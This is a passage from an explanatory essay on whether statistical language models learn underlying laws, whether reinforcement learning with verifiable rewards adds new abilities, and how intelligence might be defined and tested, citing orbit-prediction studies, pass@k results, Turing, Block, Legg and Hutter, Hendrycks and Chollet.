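The two studies together show that accurate prediction doesn't determine which description of the data a network will learn, much as the Manhattan networks did with legal turns. In these two studies, simple changes to the learner affected which description it learned, without giving it any information about gravity.

But Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. A researcher who didn't know the law would probably have compared the networks' forecasts and kept the one that fitted ellipses. The other two changes, continuous coordinates and noise, are less open to this objection because they improved the forecasts, and a researcher could have chosen them for that reason alone. Physicists also often assume that the near future depends mostly on the present, so a scientist might try a short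 memory without knowing the law. They would still need a reason to prefer the network that forecast less accurately, such as its performance on a new kind of problem.

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that such assumptions needn't contain much knowledge of the law, but that "without them, it is impossible to learn". Its experiments show that certain networks failed to learn one law from data that ellipses describe perfectly, which doesn't establish that learning is impossible without such assumptions.

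*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that learning a physical law from data alone is impossible in general. The researchers further trained six image-to-video models on 5,206 clips of lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The loss measured only how closely their output matched the clips. The researchers then looked for a subtle property of pendulums, that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. A swing of 60° takes 7.1 per cent longer than one of 10°, but in the training clips this effect accounted for only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement.

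Five of the six models reproduced the law when the researchers released an object from various angles with the ceiling still, although in the training clips the object always started at rest and was then shaken. Four of the five needed two seconds of earlier motion as input. Given a single frame of an object at 60°, one of these four generated a video in which the object hung motionless at that angle. Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure to infer the object's state from one frame, since the same model follows the law once it is given some movement.

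A network can learn a faint regularity from prediction alone if the regularity affects the data. Li and colleagues count a law as learned when the generated motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. Vafa and colleagues set a harder standard by requiring the network to use the law in a different task. The video models had also learned from a great deal of other video beforehand.

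Adding physics to the training can also help. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and the long memory but also trained the network to calculate each planet's angular momentum. This quantity stays constant along an orbit, which explains another of Kepler's rules, that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The extra task improved the forecasts, even though the network didn't use these calculations to generate the forecasts. But they also found that a network can get better at calculating a physical quantity without getting better at predicting motion over long periods.

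### From orbits to text

A very short memory wouldn't work as a remedy for a language model, because the meaning of a sentence often depends on something many words earlier. But a language model may have the same problem with tokens. If two numbers close in size begin as unrelated tokens, the model has to learn from examples that they are close.

Text is also more varied than the simulated orbits, which should favour learning general laws. A network that sees only ellipses gains nothing from knowing about force, but the law of gravity helps predict passages about tides, falling objects, satellites and the discovery of Neptune. Some passages state the law outright and work through problems that use it. Learning one rule may be easier than learning a separate shortcut for each topic. The orbit studies don't test whether varied data helps in this way, though, and the three language models failed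 to apply a law that their training text explained.

Neither orbit study therefore shows that a model trained on text has failed to learn the laws behind what it predicts. But both make it less safe to infer from accurate predictions that a model knows those laws, especially laws that would rarely help it predict its training text.

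## Does reinforcement learning take systems beyond their training data?

The averaging claim is about systems that learn to imitate text. Today's language models have also learned from their own attempts at problems, so some of their training data did not come from people. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, argued that "next-word prediction" had started to become outdated with ChatGPT, because training on human preferences had already moved its probabilities away from those of internet text.

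Preference training mostly changes how a model answers. Developers have since added training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

These systems also write out long reasoning before they answer. Some make several attempts and choose among them by a vote or a check, and many can search the web or run a program and read the result. If a model writes and runs a program to multiply two large numbers, the product enters its context even if it has never appeared in any text. But as with GeneGPT and its genetics databases, success with such help doesn't show what the training added.

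### One training step

Suppose a model makes four attempts at 17 × 24, and a program gives each a score of 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 if it isn't. (The attempts are invented.)

| Working | Answer | Score | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 | 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58 | 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20 × 24 = 480, minus 3 × 24 = 72 | 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| none | 428 | 0 | −0.58 |

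A common algorithm called GRPO calculates the adjustment for attempt $i$ by comparing its score $r_i$ with the scores of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Leaving out some safeguards against large changes, the algorithm then shifts the weights to increase

$$\sum_i A_i\log p(\text{attempt}_i)$$

If every $A_i$ were 1 and the attempts were human text, this would be the same as lowering the pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning differs because the model writes the attempts, and a negative adjustment makes an attempt less likely.

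Every token in an attempt gets the same adjustment, including the correct steps in a wrong answer. Comparing several attempts partly makes up for this. "17 × 20 = 340" gets +1.73 from the first attempt and −0.58 from the second, so overall it becomes more likely. After "17 × 4 =", the first attempt makes 68 more likely and the second makes 58 less likely. If each started with a probability of 50 per cent, a small step might raise 68 to 56 per cent and lower 58 to 44 per cent.

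People supply only the question and the answer, so the model may arrive at reasoning that nobody has written down. That reasoning may be faulty. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) points out that the score depends only on the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer gets the full reward.

If all four attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the model therefore gets no learning signal from the problems that most need new reasoning. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that the method can add abilities.

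### Evidence that it only makes models more reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A single attempt shows how reliable a model is, but they argue that hundreds of attempts show which problems it can solve at all.

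They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model with about seven billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems. They then tested it on those problems, on 821 new ones of the same kind, and on a separate set called MATH500:

| Problems | One attempt: before | One attempt: after | 256 attempts: before | 256 attempts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New, same kind | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
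| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The trained model was far more likely to be right on its first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than the base model. With many attempts, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more often and lose some of the rarer ones. In their experiments, it did not extend what a model could solve, but distillation did. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had.

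The trained models didn't always lose rarer solutions. When the researchers compared six training algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH500 with 256 attempts, scoring between 96.4 and 97.4 per cent. The losses were clearer after longer training.

A later experiment shows that a base model could have written most of a trained model's answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had the base model answer 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models favoured different next tokens, which was about 4 per cent of tokens. First-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

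This fits the view that training mainly improves a model's choices among things it can already do. The base model could carry out the steps but wasn't good at choosing them. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4 per cent is about 250 choices per answer, and each one affects everything after it. When the researchers used the token the base model ranked highest at the points of disagreement, most of the gain beyond the opening word disappeared.

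### What success in many attempts measures

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, so luck doesn't explain most of the result. They saw the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance.

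Deciding how many attempts should count is harder. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution. When 256 attempts are allowed, a model that succeeds once gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time, although a user who can't check the answers couldn't tell which one was right. If a base model already solves 96.2 per cent of the problems, training can add at most 3.8 percentage points. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a blog post about their own experiments, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that the negative findings hold only for tasks like these, which the base model already does well.

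Reliability and ability are also hard to separate in long problems. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will get through all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but in practice it can now solve a problem it couldn't before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in much this way.

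### Problems the starting model never solved

Problems that the starting model fails however often it tries are a better test of whether training adds ability. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based such problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by their strips of coloured tape. They invented a small programming language for the solutions, so no existing text could contain them. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept robots whose tape includes a certain sequence of colours. A chat-tuned Qwen model with four billion weights solved none of these in 128 attempts.

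Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This produced a few complete solutions, and they switched back to all-or-nothing scores. For about 450 more training steps, the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles.

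On this family, training clearly did more than make the model repeat an answer it already gave occasionally. However, the same method failed on a harder family, where the model solved no puzzles. The researchers had also designed the partial credit that got training started. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that mixing in easier versions of the task can also get training started, because the model can learn the skills it needs from them.

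Many of the reported new abilities are combinations of old ones. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model to apply individual operations to strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on combined operations then taught it to handle combinations it hadn't seen, including longer chains than any it had trained on. Next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of training can teach different things, though the tasks were artificial.

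Other researchers found more limited gains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to combine skills only if its earlier training had included some problems that required combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features, such as gravity or a moving box, their model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems with certain new pairs of features. They suggest that pieces of a program are easier to join than pieces of a mathematical argument.

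Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The pretraining problems took between two and ten operations, and reinforcement learning never increased the share of these that a model could solve in 128 attempts. But when they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, the model solved more of those and also more problems with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems far beyond the model's range didn't have the same effect.

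On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because pretraining had already covered ordinary mathematics and coding well. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. But the new abilities that reinforcement learning does produce lie close to the old ones. In both *OMEGA* and the study by Sun and colleagues, success stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of strategy. All these experiments used fairly small open models, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

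### Learning without human examples

In games, reinforcement learning has gone far beyond human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without any human games. It was given the rules, started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to predict both the move the search would favour and the winner of the game. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player. AlphaZero, the later program that Chiang compared with rats, did the same in chess.

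AlphaGo Zero's network was a statistical model trained with familiar losses, log loss for predicting moves and squared error for predicting the winner. So a system can learn by fitting a network to past data and still surpass every human player, if the data come from its own play instead of from people. This refutes the general claim that a fitted model can only reproduce what people already know.

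But Go is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. The rules determine exactly what each move does and who has won, and a program can play millions of games against an opponent as good as itself. Nothing similar exists for writing history or advising a patient. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model also has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program. On each turn, a Go player chooses among at most 361 points and a pass, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{47}$ different ten-token sequences. A network that started by producing random text would almost never earn a reward, so reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. The model's first attempts are sensible, but most of what it tries stays close to what people have written.

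### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that imitating people is the wrong starting point. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what would happen. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a real goal, because a prediction doesn't change the text that comes next. He also argued that an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens, while a model in normal use gets no signal showing whether it said the right thing.

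One reply is that text records what happened when people acted, so a model can learn about consequences second-hand. Another is that reinforcement learning gives models a goal and feedback. When Patel brought up models trained to solve mathematics problems, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves.

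Sutton's description fits base models. It fits less well once a model has written thousands of programs and learned from whether they ran, because a test result shows what happened rather than what somebody would say. This feedback is still narrow. Yue and colleagues note that a model usually gets a single score at the end of an attempt, with no chance to revise its work in response. Companies also generally keep the weights fixed once a model is in use, so it can take account of a mistake within a conversation but doesn't learn from it permanently. Sutton objects to learning by imitation and wants machines to learn more from experience. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, he doesn't claim that no machine could be intelligent.

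### What still applies to today's systems

Only a base model is trained solely to match the distribution of human text. In the 17 × 24 example, a model that perfectly imitated its own four attempts would keep answering 408 a quarter of the time. Reinforcement learning makes 408 more likely because it is correct, even though wrong answers are more common among those attempts. So for problems with checkable answers, it is wrong to describe today's systems as returning the average, or even the most common, human response.

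These systems still depend on human text, because the attempts that reinforcement learning improves come from a model pretrained on it. The criticism that they only model their training data is also stronger where no program can check the answer. A model learns to write essays or give personal advice mainly from human examples and ratings, and getting better at arithmetic may not help much with either.

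## What would a statistical model have to do to count as intelligent?

Reinforcement learning can make a language model much better at mathematics without making it better at advising a patient. Whether such a system counts as intelligent depends on what it can do and on what "intelligent" means. Researchers have proposed standards based on how a system behaves, how it works inside, how broad its abilities are and how quickly it learns. Any such standard can go wrong by including something that clearly isn't intelligent or by excluding something that is.

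### Turing's game

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell the difference. Turing expected that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

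The Turing test needs no theory of thought. It judges machines by the standard people use for one another, since nobody can inspect another person's thoughts. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes it as a test of language use, which is evidence of understanding, which in turn is evidence of intelligence. He lists three claims that can't all be true: anything that passes the test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models are stochastic parrots that don't think. In his view, many non-experts accept that the models pass and treat them as intelligent, while many experts deny that they pass, because the models still lack important parts of cognition.

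In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter review the usual objections to the imitation game. A machine would reveal itself by doing long sums too quickly, so it has to fake human weaknesses. In one contest, a judge decided that a human contestant was a machine because no person could know so much about Shakespeare. The game would also exclude an intelligent animal or a visitor from another planet, and it can pass machines that don't deserve to pass. In the Loebner competition, which limited the topics of conversation, the most successful programs concentrated on imitating human mistakes.

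Turing's game has a further drawback for the dispute over statistical models, because it is so close to pretraining. Legg and Hutter note that a program that predicted dialogue extremely well could pass, since it could identify the replies a person might plausibly give at each point. A base model with the lowest possible loss on human conversations would therefore do well at the game if the judges' questions resembled those conversations. People who think such prediction requires a model of human thought would count this as success, but the game can't show whether they are right or whether, as others would say, the model has only done what it was trained to do.

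### Block's table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without doing anything that looks like thinking. A team of programmers with unlimited time would write a table containing a sensible reply to every conversation that could happen within some time limit. The machine would look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply. Because it never works anything out, Block concluded that the only intelligence involved is the programmers'. He argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

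The table would have to be enormous. With 10,000 possible words, the number of possible sequences of 100 words is

$$10{,}000^{100}=\left(10^4\right)^{100}=10^{400}$$

and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of these sequences are gibberish, so a careful programmer could leave them out. But even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, $10^{100}$ conversations would remain. If every atom in the universe could store a billion billion of them, there would be room for one in a hundred. A hundred words take less than a minute to say.

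No physical system, including a language model, can therefore be Block's machine. Suppose a model trained on ten trillion words. Its training text contains at most $10^{13}$ different 100-word passages, so it covers at most one in $10^{87}$ of the sensible 100-word conversations. Almost every conversation of that length is new to the model, so it can reply sensibly only by using the same knowledge in many different conversations.

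This doesn't refute Block's main point that intelligent behaviour isn't the same thing as intelligence, because a merely conceivable machine is enough to show that. Nor is a system intelligent just because it isn't a complete table, since methods cruder than thinking can also work without one. François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence Chiang relied on in the comparison with rats, gives an example in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It is a table that answers each new input with the stored response to the most similar old one. He argues that, with enough examples, such a table could master any video game, although it only copies what worked in a similar situation. Claude's method for adding 36 and 59 also relies partly on a table.

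Researchers therefore have to look at how a system generalises, and if they base a standard on processing, they have to specify which processes count. Legg and Hutter mention Dowe's proposal to add to Turing's test a requirement that the machine hold its knowledge in compressed form. This excludes Block's table but would probably admit every language model. Requiring the machine to work as people do would be too strict. The network that added numbers by rotating them around a circle had found a correct general rule, though people don't add that way. People also recognised one another as intelligent long before anyone knew what neurons were.

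Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent if it can succeed at a huge range of problems. They reject standards based on how an agent works internally, so it doesn't matter to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous lookup table.

### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence by psychologists and concluded that most of them shared one idea, which is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this idea into a formula:

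$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which receives observations and rewards and chooses an action after each one. An environment $\mu$ is anything that responds to those actions, such as a game, a maze or a stock market. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit.

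Suppose, for illustration, that one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 30. An agent adds about 0.0005 to its score by collecting half the possible reward in the simpler environment, but only about a billionth by collecting all of it in the more complicated one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score because chess is fairly complicated and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would score lower than a very simple program that records which action has brought reward after each observation and usually repeats it. They regard this as the right result for a measure of general intelligence.

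The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best one. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula

$$2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when $k$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 58. Nothing in the data favours 10, so a learner needs an inductive bias towards simple rules. Not everyone accepts this step. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. If the simple rule isn't more likely to be true, an agent that always bets on it isn't obviously more intelligent.

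Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a version that computers can estimate. The ranking can also change with the programming language used to measure the descriptions, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents.

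A more serious problem is that people might score badly. Legg and Hutter accept that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that a person's score might not be far above some learning algorithms' scores. Most of the environments in the sum are nothing like the world people live in. A standard that could rank a simple program above an adult measures something worth knowing, but it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether a machine is as intelligent as a person. A base model also has no score until someone connects its predictions to actions and rewards.

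### Ten human abilities

A more practical way to measure breadth is to start from tests that psychologists use on people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the range and the skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities according to which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10 per cent of the total:

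| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Newer models have since replaced both, so their total scores are out of date, but the uneven pattern of scores is still informative. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering things from the day before, such as a shopping list. It also lost marks for making up facts, which counts on this test as a failure to retrieve memories accurately.

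Developers can partly hide such gaps. If a model can't store new memories, for example, they can put a long record of earlier conversations into its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it becomes expensive and unreliable when a task takes days or weeks, and that it can give a false impression of general ability.

The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing from one session to the next could be generally intelligent, however high its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average and proposes a measure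 that takes account of how balanced the abilities are. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, for example, would reduce GPT-5's total to zero because it scored zero on long-term memory storage.

But human cases count against such a strict rule. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation, and his results on intelligence tests were normal, so a standard that gave him zero would be wrong. The simple average has a similar but smaller problem, because a deaf person loses up to 10 per cent for a reason that has little to do with intelligence. The ten scores measure how closely a system matches a typical educated adult, and someone can fall well short of that without being unintelligent.

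Researchers also disagree about which abilities belong on the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that appear in a longer version of the theory, including touch, smell and coordination. By contrast, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score that gives half its weight to sensing and movement. A machine that matched people at every kind of reasoning but had no senses or body would score at most 50 per cent, and a person with severe paralysis would also lose many marks.

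*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition measures breadth across subjects and doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. This is the most important gap for a critic who thinks language models only reproduce their training data, because a model could in principle get high marks by training on material that resembles the tests in all ten areas. To guard against this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that examiners reword questions or substitute similar ones. That would catch a model that had memorised the answers, but it might not catch one that had practised every type of question.

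### Learning efficiently

Chollet argues that a high score on a known task is never enough to show intelligence. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because people have to use their general abilities to learn the game, but we can't infer the same about a machine that engineers designed for chess. Chollet describes two ways developers can give a machine skill without intelligence. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply a vast amount of practice.

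His example of practice is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat some of the best players in the world. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players well below champion level took only days to find ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

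He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills over some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalise from that experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and practise a new kind of puzzle. One solves 80 per cent of fresh puzzles after ten examples, and the other needs 10,000 examples to do as well. The first is more intelligent by this definition, even if the second does slightly better after a million examples.

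A fair test needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as the system, because otherwise the developers may have done the thinking for it. The test should also rely only on knowledge that people have from birth or soon after. According to Chollet, this knowledge includes basic notions of number and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things pursue goals. He built the first ARC-AGI puzzles on these principles.

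Chollet's definition is harder to apply to a language model than to a chess program. In his terms, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the finished network is only a "skill program" that it produces. Pretraining looks like a very inefficient way to learn, since it takes far more words than any child hears. But a finished model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, so one could treat the model as the learner and everything from pretraining as its prior knowledge. It might then learn quickly, but it would start with far more knowledge than a person does, and comparing the two would be fair only on tasks where that knowledge didn't help.

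Defining intelligence as efficient learning can also exclude too much. If a machine needed a thousand times as much experience as a person but could then solve new problems in every field of science, it would be strange to call it unintelligent because it learned slowly. The definition can include too much as well, because a simple animal might learn a few easy tasks from very little practice and then never get any further. Chollet can answer that the range of tasks also counts, but somebody then has to decide how much breadth makes up for slow learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday idea reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and allows that others may be valid.

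Legg and Hutter partly agree with him. Their formula gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from their observations, because slow learners miss early rewards. But they see no reason for the formula to include the amount of computation an agent uses. They write that if a rat learned and solved problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain.

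### Coping without preparation

Landgrebe and Smith set the most demanding standard, requiring an adequate response without any preparation. They add that much of what people do relies on unconscious practical know-how, for which they think suitable training data could never exist.

The standard depends on what counts as "preparation". If evolution and childhood count, people fail too. If only practice for the particular situation counts, a newborn who grips a finger passes, although the grip is a reflex. The standard might also exclude some of the best examples of human intelligence, such as a surgeon who can deal calmly with an unexpected bleed because of long training.

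Landgrebe and Smith also propose testing machines on constantly renewed material that their developers kept out of training. Taken literally, their prediction that machines can't handle unseen sequences of tokens is already false. Language models regularly handle sensible conversations of 100 words, almost all of which are absent from the training text, as the calculation about Block's table shows. The prediction would be easier to defend if it were about new kinds of situation rather than new sequences of words. Their test would then be close to Chollet's and would need some measure of how new a situation is.

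### Do current systems already meet a human standard?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes, arguing that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They considered it unfair to require a machine to be perfect or an expert in every field, since no person is.

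Landgrebe and Smith answer no, and don't think better results would change the answer. They argue that a fixed benchmark can show only that a model does well on one distribution of questions, not how it will cope when the world changes. Hendrycks and colleagues also judged that the systems of 2025 fell well short, and thought a score of 100 per cent unlikely within a year. Their group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they treat the remaining gaps as problems that engineers might solve.

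Much of this disagreement is about the standard. Someone could accept everything Chen and colleagues report about what the models can do and still agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a system without lasting memory doesn't match an educated adult. Molaison didn't match one either, though he was intelligent. The two positions conflict only if "human-level" requires the full range of normal human abilities.

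Landgrebe and Smith disagree with Chen and colleagues about what fitted models can do, as well as about what the word "intelligent" means. If models can learn to handle new kinds of situation, Landgrebe and Smith are wrong about what fitted models can do. Rapaport thinks that whether people take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. That may be true of the social effects of chatbots, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust a model with a problem nobody has solved before.

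### Requirements that several standards share

The standards overlap enough to produce a short list of requirements, which can concern a system's output, the process behind it, or how the system learns.

| Requirement | What it concerns | Where it comes from | How people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving new problems | Output | Legg and Hutter, Hendrycks and colleagues, Chollet, Landgrebe and Smith | Well, if the problems suit human minds |
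| Using knowledge from one area in another | Learning | Legg and Hutter, Chollet | Unevenly, and often only after a hint |
| Learning from few examples | Learning | Chollet, and partly Legg and Hutter and Hendrycks and colleagues | Well on many everyday tasks |
| Giving consistent answers to reworded questions | Output, as evidence about process | Hendrycks and colleagues | Often badly |
| Pursuing a goal over many steps | Output | Legg and Hutter, and partly Hendrycks and colleagues | Well over days or months, less well over decades |

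Only the requirement about rewording gives much evidence about a model's process, and that evidence is indirect. If a model answers a question correctly but fails when someone changes the names in it, it probably relied on the wording. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because several different processes could produce them. Block's table would meet all five requirements if it were big enough. It could even appear to learn, since each reply can depend on the whole conversation so far. Its impossible size excludes it, so the requirements are useful only for judging systems that could exist.

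People don't meet these requirements perfectly. Chollet notes that people find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points with little effort. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. People can also hardly think in four dimensions. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found that many people failed to solve a medical puzzle even though they had just read a military story with the same solution. Most of them could solve it once someone told them the story might help.

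Rewording a question can change people's answers too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 per cent chose it.

People sometimes fail these requirements too, so an occasional failure doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent. Tests of each requirement need to compare the machine with people who had the same information, time and tools. Without that comparison, a score may only reflect how hard or easy the test is.

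## Which tests can tell a chat simulator from general intelligence?

Most people judge a chatbot by talking to it, which mainly tests whether its replies resemble an intelligent person's. A system might produce such replies without having the abilities they suggest. A useful test has to distinguish this kind of system, a chat simulator, from one that has those abilities.

### A model that plays characters

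A base model has no fixed character and can continue a physicist's lecture or a conspiracy theorist's rant, depending on the text it receives. An online essay from 2022 therefore proposed thinking of language models as simulators, which produce characters much as a weather simulation produces storms. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this idea. It describes a chatbot as a language model that receives a description of a helpful assistant, followed by the user's words, and continues the script in that role.

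They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but the chatbot never picks one at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model similarly holds many possible characters at once, and that the conversation gradually narrows them down. This is like the weighting of Ann and Ben by the words seen so far.

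A transcript of the game wouldn't show the difference, because each answer is consistent with the others. The difference appears only when someone rewinds the game. Shanahan and colleagues add that developers can easily remove it by letting the chatbot write down its object where the user can't see it.

The simulator idea doesn't imply that a model's abilities are fake, though people often take it that way. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the underlying model has beliefs or goals of its own, but they also write that its capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can produce. If a model can play the part of a chess master whose moves are consistently good, it can find good chess moves.

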